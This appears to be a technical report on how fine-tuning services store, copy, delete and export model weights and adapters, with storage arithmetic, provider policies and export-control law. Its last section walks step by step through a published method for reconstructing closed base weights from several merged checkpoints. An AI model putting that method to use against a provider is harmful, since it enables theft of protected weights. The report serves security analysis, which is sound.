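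Inference needs no restart checkpoints, since a crashed server can just load the weights again. Microsoft's interruptible training tier has to save some state so that a job can resume, but that state could be small because Microsoft uses LoRA. Restart checkpoints are the provider's working files, which it can delete when the job ends, unlike the finished checkpoints that customers deploy.

If accelerator memory runs short, a job can offload some of its state to the host, the computer the chips are attached to. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a setup where the 32-bit parameters sit in the host's main memory while the GPU keeps a 16-bit copy. A later system, ZeRO-Infinity, also uses solid-state disks, according to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022). Offloading puts the most precise copy of the model where the host's operating system,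 and perhaps its administrators, can read it. A copy on disk may outlast the job unless the provider erases it or destroys its encryption key. Encrypting the accelerator's memory doesn't protect data that has left it.

Offloading keeps weights in the host's memory for longer than inference does, but the exposure isn't entirely new, because inference servers also tend to pass weights through that memory when they start up. With LoRA, the job may need to offload only the adapter's optimizer state, which doesn't expose the base weights.

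Crash dumps affect both training and inference. When a program fails, the system can save the contents of memory to a file for engineers to study. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* explains that GPU dumps are off by default but, once enabled, include all the memory they can reach unless the user chooses otherwise. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025) warns that this can mean hundreds of gigabytes for a program serving a large model. It recommends settings that leave out most GPU memory and advises against enabling the feature in production because it slows programs down.

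You's advice also includes writing dumps to persistent storage, because a file inside a container disappears with the container. This is sensible for debugging but risky with secret weights, because a full dump could end up in a folder that many engineers can open. Fine-tuning may make such dumps more likely, since unusual customer data can crash training software and give engineers a reason to investigate. A provider can greatly reduce the danger by excluding GPU memory from every dump.

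### Training on quantised, frozen weights

A provider could avoid much of this exposure by giving the training cluster only a 4-bit copy of the base model and training only adapters. There would then be no master copy of the base model and no base weights in restart checkpoints. The method is practical. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) notes that QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU.

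If the serving fleet already uses the same 4-bit weights, the training cluster holds nothing more valuable than the fleet does. But a 4-bit copy of a large model is still worth stealing, so the cluster needs protection. A provider could choose an even coarser base, and *LowRA* (2025) describes how to train adapters with fewer than two bits per base weight. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such a base might be almost worthless without an adapter, but the customer's adapter would then have to make up for the base's lost precision as well as learn the new task.

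If the provider adds the finished adapter to the 4-bit weights and rounds the sum to 4 bits again, the rounding can erase the customer's training, a problem that *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. Keeping the adapter separate avoids both this problem and the creation of another complete model file. Customers who want full fine-tuning would need a different service.

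A job that loads the 16-bit weights and quantises them itself exposes the more precise copy to anyone who has broken into the job. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the 4-bit files elsewhere and give the job's service identity permission to read only those files.

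## How customer checkpoints multiply stored copies

When a fine-tuning job ends, the provider can clear the accelerators' memory within seconds, but the files saved for the customer stay in storage, often for months, and each new job adds more. The risk to the base weights depends mainly on whether these files are complete models.

### Adapters, merged checkpoints and fully fine-tuned checkpoints

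A rank-16 adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 0.55 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model itself. A thief who steals only an adapter for a closed model cannot run it without the base model. If the base is an open-weight model, the thief can download it and add the adapter to get the customer's complete tuned model.

A merged checkpoint is as large as the base model and runs without it. *Merging LoRA Adapters*, a guide from Nebius, a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, includes a script that adds the adapter to the base weights and saves the result as an ordinary model file.

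A fully fine-tuned checkpoint is as large and complete as a merged one, so the difference hardly matters to a thief. But a provider can delete a merged checkpoint and rebuild it later from the base model and the adapter, while deleting the only copy of a fully fine-tuned checkpoint destroys the customer's work.

Choosing LoRA doesn't guarantee that the provider stores only an adapter. According to AWS's *Model Merge*, a LoRA job on one of Amazon's closed Nova models produces both a set of adapters and "a fully merged model". For each weight matrix W, the merged version is

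W' = W + s(α/r)BA

Here r is the adapter's rank, α is a scaling constant, and s is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much of the new training goes into the result. Customers can set s for supervised fine-tuning. The default is 1, but they might lower it if the tuned model has become worse at tasks outside its training data. At s = 0, the BA term disappears, so by this formula a customer's first job would save an exact copy of the base model.

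For full fine-tuning, AWS takes a weighted average of the base and tuned weights, where s is the share given to the tuned weights. If s is 0.3, each number in the file is 0.7 times the base weight plus 0.3 times the tuned weight.

### Counting the copies

The storage that customers' models need is

customers × jobs per customer × checkpoints per job × copies of each checkpoint × file size

OpenAI and Microsoft both keep three checkpoints per job. If 1,000 customers each run one job, and each checkpoint is a complete 140 GB model stored once, the total is

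1,000 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 140 GB = 420,000 GB, or 420 TB

The stored checkpoints amount to 3,000 complete models. If the provider saves only adapters, each 0.39% of the model's size, they total about 1.6 TB and include no complete model.

Customers often run more than one job. AWS's *Iterative Training* suggests planning for three to five rounds on complex tasks, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint. Customers need to keep at least some earlier checkpoints in case a new round makes the model worse. The table shows what happens if each customer runs four jobs and keeps everything in two places.

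| What the provider saves | Calculation | Storage | Complete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete models, one job | 1,000 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 140 GB | 420 TB | 3,000 |
| Adapters, one job | 1,000 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 0.55 GB | 1.6 TB | 0 |
| Complete models, four jobs, two places | 1,000 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 140 GB | 3,360 TB | 24,000 |
| Adapters, four jobs, two places | 1,000 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 0.55 GB | 13 TB | 0 |

"Copies" here means files with their own location and permissions. Storage systems also duplicate data internally in case a disk fails, but the file's permissions usually cover those duplicates too.

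### Retention and copying

Microsoft stores tuned models for free until the customer deploys them, so customers have no financial reason to delete old ones. The stored files are probably adapters, since Microsoft trains with LoRA and storing complete models for free would be expensive.

According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, a tuned model stays by default in the region of the customer's Azure resource, but it can leave in several ways. In *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (August 2025), Muralidharan announced that customers could copy checkpoints to other regions and subscriptions within one organisation's Azure directory. Deleting the original doesn't delete the copy. Microsoft explained in December 2025 that the copy doesn't appear in the web interface or in the API's list of checkpoints, so customers have to know its exact name to use it,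 and a new administrator could easily be unaware that it exists.

Microsoft also lets customers deploy a tuned model in another region, or in another organisation's directory if they have credentials for both. Its cheaper "global" deployments may temporarily store the customer's weights outside the customer's chosen geography. davevoutila (2025) warns in *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* that with global training, Microsoft may also copy the customer's "resulting model weights" to another region.

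Amazon handles Nova checkpoints differently because Nova's weights are secret. AWS stores the checkpoints in what it calls escrow buckets, storage areas in accounts that AWS manages. The customer receives a small file containing the checkpoint's address and can pass that address to another training job, an evaluation or an inference service. AWS bills the customer for the storage and keeps each checkpoint until someone deletes it.

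One Nova job can produce several stored models. To use the result on Bedrock, the customer can import it as a custom model, which AWS also stores and manages. The import probably creates a second copy, because nothing suggests that it deletes the original from the escrow bucket. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, a custom model is initially available only in one region and one account, but customers can copy some types of model to other regions. They can also share models with other accounts in the same organisation, and the recipient must copy a shared model to a region before using it. If AWS supports all these steps for a fully fine-tuned Nova model, one checkpoint could become four complete models: the escrow original, the Bedrock import, a copy in another region and a copy in another account in the organisation.

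OpenAI may keep storing models after its fine-tuning service ends. It defines a shutdown as the point when a model is no longer accessible, which doesn't require deleting the files.

### Deletion and encryption keys

It isn't clear how a customer deletes a Nova checkpoint. In January 2026, AWS told customers in its *Amazon Nova customization FAQs* to contact support to clean up files in the service-managed bucket. A few months earlier, AWS had given customers in China the same advice and called the step optional. By August, AWS was advising customers to delete intermediate checkpoints and set lifecycle policies, which are rules that archive or delete files after a certain time. This suggests customers can now do this themselves, but AWS didn't include instructions for doing so in a bucket it owns. Customers may still need to contact support.

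On Azure, customers can delete a tuned model themselves, but only after removing its deployment. They must then delete any copies in other regions one by one.

Destroying an encryption key makes every file that uses it unreadable, including any that the customer has forgotten. Customers have only recently had this option for custom Nova models. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* still ruled out customers' own keys for the service-managed bucket. By August 2026, AWS accepted them, but customers who used one had to provide the same key for every later round of training and when importing the model into Bedrock. A single key can therefore encrypt the whole series of checkpoints, but copies made on Bedrock may use a different one, because AWS lets customers choose a key when copying a model.

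Destroying a key also doesn't erase weights that a chip has already decrypted and loaded. Microsoft says that tuned models already deployed on Azure keep serving traffic until someone deletes the deployments.

Encryption mainly protects against someone who gets hold of the disks or the raw files. It doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to decrypt. The provider's systems must decrypt a checkpoint whenever they serve it or train it further, so their service identities are an obvious target.

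A provider can limit how long those identities have access. For one type of SageMaker customisation job, AWS gives the service temporary permission to encrypt and decrypt the current job's checkpoint. If the job continues from an earlier checkpoint encrypted with a customer's key, the service gets a separate, decrypt-only permission for that checkpoint. AWS withdraws all these permissions when the job ends. An intruder who took over the service later couldn't use them to read the checkpoint, but other permissions, such as those for serving the model, might still allow it.

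### Do more copies mean more risk?

The effect of extra copies depends on whether they can leak separately. Suppose that each of 3,000 complete models had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one would leak is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Now suppose all 3,000 share one key and one access policy, and a thief can steal any of them only by defeating that policy, which also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening. There is then a 0.01% chance that all the models leak, and otherwise none do. If the provider divides the files among ten regions, each with its own key and administrators and the same chance of failure, the chance that at least one region's models leak is about 0.1%.

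Real storage falls between these cases. One stolen administrator account might expose thousands of files, while a mistake in one customer's settings might expose only that customer's files. The number of independent ways to reach a complete model is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of files.

One customer's merged checkpoint is enough to expose the base weights. Stealing more checkpoints reveals little more about the base model, although comparing several may help to recover the original weights exactly. This is a reason to keep complete models in as few separately run places as possible.

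Customers have the opposite interest, because separate keys can confine a failure to one customer, while the failure of a shared key exposes everybody's models. The two interests are compatible when a customer's key adds to the protection of the provider's own access rules, so that a thief has to defeat both. They conflict when a customer's credentials are enough to read a complete model without any further check by the provider, because a lapse by any one of 1,000 customers can then expose the base weights.

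Old checkpoints are a particular concern because nobody needs to look at them, whereas a provider usually has to keep its serving fleet patched and monitored. An archived checkpoint may keep permissions set years ago for staff who have since left. RAND's warning about forgotten, less secure copies applies here, for example to a copy that doesn't appear in the usual list. If such a copy leaked on Azure, the customer would probably bear the loss, because the file is probably only an adapter.

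### When storing only adapters isn't enough

A provider can avoid most of these problems by storing only adapters. In the first example above, this cuts the number of complete models in customer storage from 3,000 to zero. It also removes the conflict over keys, because each customer can have a separate key without creating another way to steal the base weights. If a customer pays for dedicated hardware, the provider can add the adapter to the base weights in memory without ever saving the merged model.

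Adapters get bigger with higher ranks and repeated training. The SageMaker options that AWS lists go up to rank 128, and at that rank an adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 3.1% as many numbers as the matrix itself. When a customer trains a Nova model with LoRA in several rounds, AWS adds together the products BA from each round. Storing that sum exactly as one pair of thin matrices can require a rank as high as all the rounds' ranks combined. Five rounds at rank 16 could need rank 80, which is about 2% of the size of the original matrix and still far from a complete model.

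Full fine-tuning, which accounts for part of Amazon's Nova business, is the main exception because it produces no adapter. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends it for customers with tens of thousands of training records. According to AWS, continued pre-training on Nova also saves its checkpoint directly as the final model. AWS requires every round to use the same technique, so customers who start with full fine-tuning can't switch to LoRA later to save space, and each round saves another complete model.

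The provider could instead save the difference between the tuned and base weights for every parameter. A thief would need the base model to use these differences, just as with an adapter. But they take up as much space as the full model unless the provider compresses them, and heavy compression might lose some of the fine-tuning.

Storing only adapters also does not prevent extra copies of the provider's own models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that lets customers start training from checkpoints "across all phases of model development" and use new Nova models before their wide release. Amazon must keep those checkpoints where customers' jobs can load them. Each checkpoint is presumably a complete model, and the newest may be worth more to a thief than anything a customer has trained.

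## Who may download fine-tuned weights

The provider decides how to protect a checkpoint in its own storage, but once customers can download it, its secrecy also depends on their storage accounts, laptops and employees. OpenAI and Amazon keep fine-tuned versions of their closed models on their own systems, while some services that fine-tune open-weight models let customers download the resulting weights.

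### What counts as export

Export here means the provider gives the customer a file of tuned weights to keep and run on machines the customer chooses. Several other promises sound similar but leave the weights in the provider's custody.

Exclusive use means that nobody else may use the tuned model. When Amazon launched Nova Forge, its service for building custom versions of Nova, AWS chief executive Matt Garman offered customers "a proprietary model that was just for you", VentureBeat reported. Amazon can give customers exclusive use of a model without letting them download its weights.

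A customer who owns a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily get a copy of its weights. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, a customer who tunes a model on Bedrock owns the customised model, while AWS still owns the base model. This division makes sense for an adapter, which is a separate file. A merged checkpoint contains only the sum of the base weights and the customer's changes, so the customer can't take its own part without taking AWS's as well. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that other developers' models may come with the seller's own licence, so AWS's terms may not determine what a customer can do with a tuned version of Anthropic's Claude.

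A provider can also run the tuned model on hardware reserved for one customer. This keeps other customers off the machines and may keep an old model available for longer, but the provider still holds the weights. Microsoft likewise still holds the weights when a customer copies a checkpoint to another Azure region.

### Current terms

A reply in *Download Fine-Tuned Model to Local PC*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, tells a customer that he can download his training file "but not the whole model". Another thread, *Fine-Tuning Model new prompt to view*, gives the same answer. These replies are consistent with OpenAI's technical reference, which lists each checkpoint with an identifier and a model name, but they aren't contract terms.

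AWS advertises that with Nova Forge, "Your data and custom models stay in your own AWS account," but it writes in its technical documentation that it doesn't copy tuned Nova weights from its escrow buckets to the customer's account. The documentation is more specific and probably more reliable. The advertisement may mean only that the customer's account controls who can use the model.

Services for open-weight models give customers more access to tuned weights. Together AI's *Download model* describes a request that returns a compressed copy of a tuned model or checkpoint. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains that customers of Tinker, the company's training interface, can download checkpoints through expiring links. They can then run the adapter with its base model or merge the two, and publish the adapter or the merged model. To prepare a download, Thinking Machines makes a temporary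 copy and deletes it afterwards.

| Service | Base weights | What the customer gets | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | A model name; the customer can download the training file only | Undated |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models | Closed | Copies in other Azure regions and subscriptions of the same organisation | August 2025 |
| AWS, for Nova | Closed | The address of a checkpoint that AWS holds | Undated |
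| Together AI | Open | A downloadable model or checkpoint | Undated |
| Thinking Machines, for Tinker | Open | A downloadable checkpoint, which the customer can merge with its base | Undated |

Providers that fine-tune open-weight models risk little by letting customers download the resulting weights. To merge a Tinker adapter, for example, the customer gets the base model from Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Refusing downloads would protect the customer's work from careless handling, and perhaps the provider's future revenue, but it would not protect the base weights.

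A ban on downloads is also only as strong as the platform's isolation. The researchers who broke into Google's Vertex AI reached customers' adapter files even though the platform didn't let customers export them.

### The case for refusing

Exporting a merged or fully fine-tuned checkpoint gives the customer the base weights in slightly altered form. A contract can forbid the customer from sharing the file, but if an employee leaks it, the provider can't get the weights back. An employee of an early Mistral customer leaked one of Mistral's models in this way.

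The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a similar argument when it restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights in January 2025. It said that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

Exporting the weights would also end the provider's monitoring. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check for harmful content when customers deploy these models. No AWS employee reads the prompts or answers. The classifiers would run on a customer's own machines only if the customer installed them.

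A provider can also switch off a model it hosts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person would need a licence to access its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The government partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. If customers had held the weights, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using the models.

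### The case for allowing it

The same episode gives customers a reason to favor export. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it because of a dispute between its developer and the government. A copy on their own servers would have kept working, although the law might still have restricted who could use it.

Customers also lose the use of tuned models when providers retire them on a schedule. According to the documentation for Ballerina, a programming language with a connector for Azure's fine-tuning service, a base or tuned model can typically be used for two years after its creation. A bank that spent the first six months testing a tuned model could then use it for 18 months before having to replace it.

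A provider can reduce this problem without exporting anything, by giving longer notice or hosting old models for longer. It could also deposit the weights with a neutral third party, which would release them if the provider stopped serving the model. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, called escrow. Amazon's "escrow" buckets don't work this way, because AWS itself holds the files. True escrow would create another copy to protect, and releasing it would still expose the base weights, though probably after they had lost much of their value.

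Portability matters even when a service keeps running, because a customer who can leave has more bargaining power. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, tuned Nova 2 Lite on its private code. In a testimonial published by AWS, it reports that the tuned model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at generating new code. GlobalFoundries can't take that model to another cloud, but it can use its code to tune a different one. Many customers can move their data and tests more easily than their weights, although retraining costs money and the new model may behave differently. Nova Forge customers who mixed Amazon's curated data with their own presumably can't take Amazon's data with them.

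Customers who have the weights can also audit a model more deeply. They can rerun an old decision on exactly the same model years later, or hire a specialist to examine its internal workings. When BIS exempted open-weight models, it noted a related benefit, that governments and independent researchers can assess their risks. Customers can test a hosted model only through the provider's interface, and only until the provider retires it.

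The last argument is that tuned weights can retain traces of the customer's training data, so a hospital, for instance, may want to choose who holds them and in which country. Export gives the hospital that control only if the provider also deletes its own copies, because otherwise export just adds another copy that could leak.

These arguments don't justify exporting complete checkpoints of a current closed model, since one careless customer could expose weights that the provider is still selling. The arguments are stronger once the provider has stopped serving the model. Refusing to export the weights then can leave the customer without its fine-tuned model, while protecting only an old model and any techniques it might reveal.

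### An adapter without its closed base

A provider could export only the customer's adapter and keep the base model private. The customer couldn't run the adapter elsewhere, and it would stop being useful when the provider retired the base model. The file would reveal some details of the base model, such as the dimensions of the matrices the adapter modifies, but it wouldn't contain a usable copy of the model.

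The download would still have some value as a backup. If the provider accepted uploads, the customer could also upload the adapter when needed and have the provider delete it afterwards. This would give the customer more control over its data, but processing outside files would create a new way to attack the provider's systems.

The case for refusing export is therefore much weaker for adapters, but the benefits of exporting them are also much smaller. A provider that allowed it would have to make sure that customers received only the adapter, since some jobs, such as Nova LoRA jobs, also save the merged model.

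### An encrypted file on approved hardware

A provider could also give the customer an encrypted copy of the complete model that runs only in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that hides a computation's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which code is running. The provider would check that proof before releasing the decryption key.

Whether this counts as export depends mainly on how long the hardware keeps the key. If the hardware must request the key every time the model starts, the customer controls where the model runs, but the provider can block future starts. If the hardware keeps the key permanently, the customer can keep running the model after the service ends, but the provider can no longer withdraw it. A key that expires after a year would fall between the two, but no arrangement both guarantees the customer continued use and lets the provider reliably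 shut the model off.

The customer, or a thief, would also have physical possession of the machine and plenty of time to look for a flaw, and one successful attack would expose the base weights.

The 2025 US rule allowed something similar, although it relied more on secured buildings than on encryption. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, sets out the conditions for approved data-centre companies. They had to keep the most advanced closed weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit the output rate of every interface that could reach the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for the weights to leak within six months, customers could have only narrow, carefully reviewed access, "such as for inference or fine-tuning". For a 140 GB model, that threshold is about 8.9 kilobytes a second.

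### Nova Forge's unfinished models

AWS made Nova Forge generally available on 2 December 2025. Its early checkpoints are models that Amazon hasn't finished training. Some come from pre-training, when a model learns from a large amount of text, and others come from later stages, which specialise the model and teach it to follow instructions.

Customers can teach the model more if they start from an earlier stage of its training. AWS says a model learns new subjects best at the pre-training stage, so this stage suits customers with large amounts of raw text. Mid-training uses smaller updates, which help the model keep its general abilities. At either stage, customers can mix in Amazon's own training data so that the model doesn't forget what it already knows.

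In what AWS calls "open training", customers can't download the checkpoints and can only use them as starting points for training on AWS's systems. AWS says that to subscribe, a customer's account role needs a special tag and either full administrator rights or full access to SageMaker. Somebody who hijacked such a role might be able to start training jobs from the checkpoints, but these permissions don't make Amazon's weights readable.

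Amazon has more reason to refuse downloads of its early checkpoints than of an ordinary tuned model. An early checkpoint may not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief would have fewer safeguards to remove. A series of checkpoints could also help a competitor work out how Amazon trains its models. A customer could reasonably ask to export its finished model, but it has little need for a copy of Amazon's checkpoints.

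### Export-control law

In export-control law, "export" usually means sending something to another country. Copying a checkpoint from an American data centre to a Japanese one could therefore count as an export even if the provider kept custody of it. A download by an American company within the United States normally wouldn't.

The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered fine-tuned closed weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse licence applications. Companies based in the United States and 18 favoured destinations could qualify for an exemption if they met security conditions. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

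Fine-tuned models were still subject to these controls. For weights produced abroad, the text in AGORA explicitly included models modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Fine-tuned American models seem to have been covered too, since further training only adds to the number of operations. It's less clear whether an adapter alone would have been covered. Open-weight models were exempt, and remained so after a relatively small amount of further training.

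In its rule, BIS also warns American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The rule set a generous limit on fine-tuning itself. Approved data-centre companies could tune a covered model outside the favoured countries using no more than 25% of the operations used for its original training. For a model at the threshold, the limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so tuning a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400,000 of that limit.

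These controls no longer apply. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog, found that this announcement was a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule deals with chips and with data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

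The US government can still restrict individual models, as it did with its letter to Anthropic about access to two new models. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications. The Anthropic letter didn't concern tuned weights, but a similar letter could presumably require a licence for future downloads of a tuned model. It wouldn't recover files that customers already had.

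## What an exported adapter or checkpoint reveals about the base model

Someone without the base weights can't run an adapter for a closed model, but can learn a good deal from the file about the base model's design, though very little about its weights. A merged checkpoint reveals nearly everything about both, and someone with several merged checkpoints from the same base may be able to work out the original weights almost exactly. OpenAI and AWS keep both kinds of file on their own systems, so for their models this matters mainly if files leak.

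### What the form of an adapter file shows

Many tools store adapters in the format of PEFT, a software library from Hugging Face. *PEFT checkpoint format* describes a file that normally holds only the adapter's matrices and another that holds settings, usually including the base model's name, the adapter's rank and the kinds of matrix it modifies.

Every matrix has a descriptive label. In Hugging Face's example, a label containing "layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A" marks the matrix A that goes with the query matrix in the model's first layer. Query matrices are part of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to others. The usual file type, safetensors, begins with a readable list of every matrix's name, number format and dimensions, according to documentation on Docs.rs, and anyone with the file can view that list without running the model.

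B has as many rows as the base matrix it modifies, and A has as many columns, so each pair gives away the base matrix's dimensions. The highest layer number gives the number of layers. If the adapter covers all the large matrices, a reader can also estimate the size of the whole model. Suppose a file lists 80 layers, and the adapter in each layer modifies two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, two of 1,024 by 8,192 and three of 28,672 by 8,192. Those matrices hold

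80 × 8,192 × (2 × 8,192 + 2 × 1,024 + 3 × 28,672) ≈ 68.5 billion numbers

That is nearly all of a 70-billion-parameter model, and most of the rest would be in the embedding matrices. Developers of closed models often keep these figures secret.

A very short training job reveals as much of this as a long one. Thinking Machines' *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter* trains a rank-16 adapter for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on one short question and answer, for a single step. The exported adapter is about 146 MB, and its settings list 13 kinds of matrix. Some have names like q_proj and k_proj and others have names like in_proj_q and in_proj_k, which suggests that the model mixes two kinds of attention layer.

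A provider could hide some of these details. The labels are only a convention, and Thinking Machines' export tool translates them from the company's internal names. The dimensions are harder to hide if other software has to load the file. But if the customer wants the adapter only as a backup to upload again later, the provider could encrypt the whole file and reveal little beyond its size.

### What the numbers in an adapter carry

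LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base. Let s be the constant that multiplies BA, and let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would calculate for the whole matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) derives the gradients for the two thin matrices:

gradient for B = sGAᵀ

gradient for A = sBᵀG

Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at the first step and only B changes. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, B becomes

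B₁ = −ηsGA₀ᵀ

where A₀ is the random starting version of A. G comes from running the customer's text through the base model, so the adapter does carry information that depends on the base weights, though only indirectly.

Multiplying by A₀ᵀ also discards most of G. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16, it reduces each row of G from 8,192 numbers to 16.

Over a longer job, the contributions of many batches pile up in the same few numbers. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows that, leaving out s, the total change to the matrix after T steps is approximately

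−η(G₀ + G₁ + … + G_{T−1})A₀ᵀA₀

The approximation holds when the learning rate is small and the job is short. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) finds that the error bound grows with the cube of both the learning rate and the number of steps. These formulas also assume plain gradient descent. With Adam, the finished adapter is less directly related to G.

There appears to be no published method for recovering base weights from adapters alone. At rank 16, an adapter's matrices A and B together have 1/256 as many numbers as the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix they modify, so at the same precision one adapter can't specify that matrix exactly. A few hundred adapters would have enough numbers in total, but calculating the base weights from them might still be impossible.

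Some training options put pieces of the base model in the adapter file. Hugging Face explains that one of these, PiSSA, starts A and B from the base matrix's principal singular values and vectors. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. A rank-16 PiSSA adapter therefore starts as a direct copy of the 16 largest pieces of the base matrix, and training then alters the copy. Sixteen pieces out of 8,192 are unlikely to make a working model.

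PEFT also lets users fully train chosen layers and save them whole with the adapter, so the file contains slightly altered base matrices. A provider that exports adapters from a closed model would have to block both options.

### Identifying the base model

An adapter's weights can show which base model it came from, even when the settings file is missing or the label is wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a mislabelled adapter whose Hugging Face page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its settings named Llama 3 as the base. Applying it to Llama 3.1 caused large, noise-like changes in the model's behaviour.

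Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, tested identification on seven image models with the same architecture but different weights. They trained three adapters for each model on each of eight tasks, 168 in total. They then joined each adapter's changes, BA for every modified matrix, into one long list of numbers and compared pairs of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in exactly the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

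Adapters trained separately for the same task had an average similarity of 0.42 when they shared a base model and 0.0002 when their base models differed. This is probably because separately trained models arrange their internal features differently, so similar training changes their weights in unrelated ways.

Kawamoto and colleagues identified an adapter's base model by comparing the adapter with reference adapters from all seven models and choosing the model with the highest average similarity. This was correct for all 168 adapters, even when the references came only from other tasks. In that harder test, a method that used only the size of the changes was correct 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

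If this works on language models too, customers who could download adapters might use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model while keeping its name. A provider could check whether an adapter found online was trained on its own closed model. Either check would require reference adapters trained on the candidate models and would not reveal any base weights.

Adapters probably reveal more about the customer than about the base model. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the number of images used to fine-tune an image generator. *W2T* (2026) infers an adapter's performance and attributes of its training data from the weights alone, and *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tries to identify the subject area of the training data.

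### Recovering the base from merged checkpoints

Anyone who has both a merged checkpoint and its adapter can subtract the adapter and get the base weights, apart from rounding errors. Amazon's LoRA jobs on Nova save both, so a thief who stole the full output of one job could do this.

Recovering the base weights is harder without the adapter files. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that several merged checkpoints from the same base can be enough. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, treats each matrix in the model separately and works without training data or running the model.

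Call the unknown base matrix W. The attacker has n merged versions of it, W′₁ to W′ₙ. Each is W plus an unknown change Mᵢ, and because LoRA produced that change, its rank is at most r. The method looks for the W and the changes that minimise

Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with each Mᵢ of rank r or less

The double bars mean that the attacker squares every number in the matrix and adds up the results. Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem is easy if the other half is known. The attacker starts by averaging the merged matrices to get a first estimate of W, and then alternates between two steps:

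1. Subtract the current estimate of W from each merged matrix, and keep only the r largest pieces of what is left. These are the new estimates of the changes.
2. Subtract each estimated change from its merged matrix, and average the results. This is the new estimate of W.

A three-by-three matrix shows how this works. Suppose the base is

```
5  1  2
0  4  1
3  2  6
```

and three customers' adapters each add 9 to a different number on the diagonal. The first turns the 5 into 14, the second turns the 4 into 13, and the third turns the 6 into 15. A matrix with only one non-zero number has rank 1, so each of these changes has rank 1.

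Averaging the three merged matrices gives 8, 7 and 9 on the diagonal, each of which is 3 too high. Subtracting this average from the first customer's matrix leaves 6, −3 and −3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The largest rank-1 piece is the 6, so the method uses it as the estimate of the first customer's change and subtracts it, which lowers the 14 to 8. The other two customers' matrices already have the correct value, 5, in that position, and subtracting the estimates of their changes doesn't change it. The new average is (8 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6, which is only 1 too high. The same happens to the other two diagonal numbers. Each further round divides the error by three, to 1/3, then 1/9, and so on.

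Real adapters have higher ranks, and Horwitz and colleagues found that allowing the full rank from the start could make the method slow and inaccurate. They added a rank scheduler, which first limits the changes to rank 1 and doubles the limit whenever progress stalls. If the limit is still below the full rank halfway through the run, the scheduler raises it to the full rank.

The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. Subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between two low-rank changes. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks, so the attacker can estimate each rank by comparing every pair of models. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations, and it worked in all of them. When they put a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they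 could also identify it as coming from a different base, because its differences from the others had full rank.

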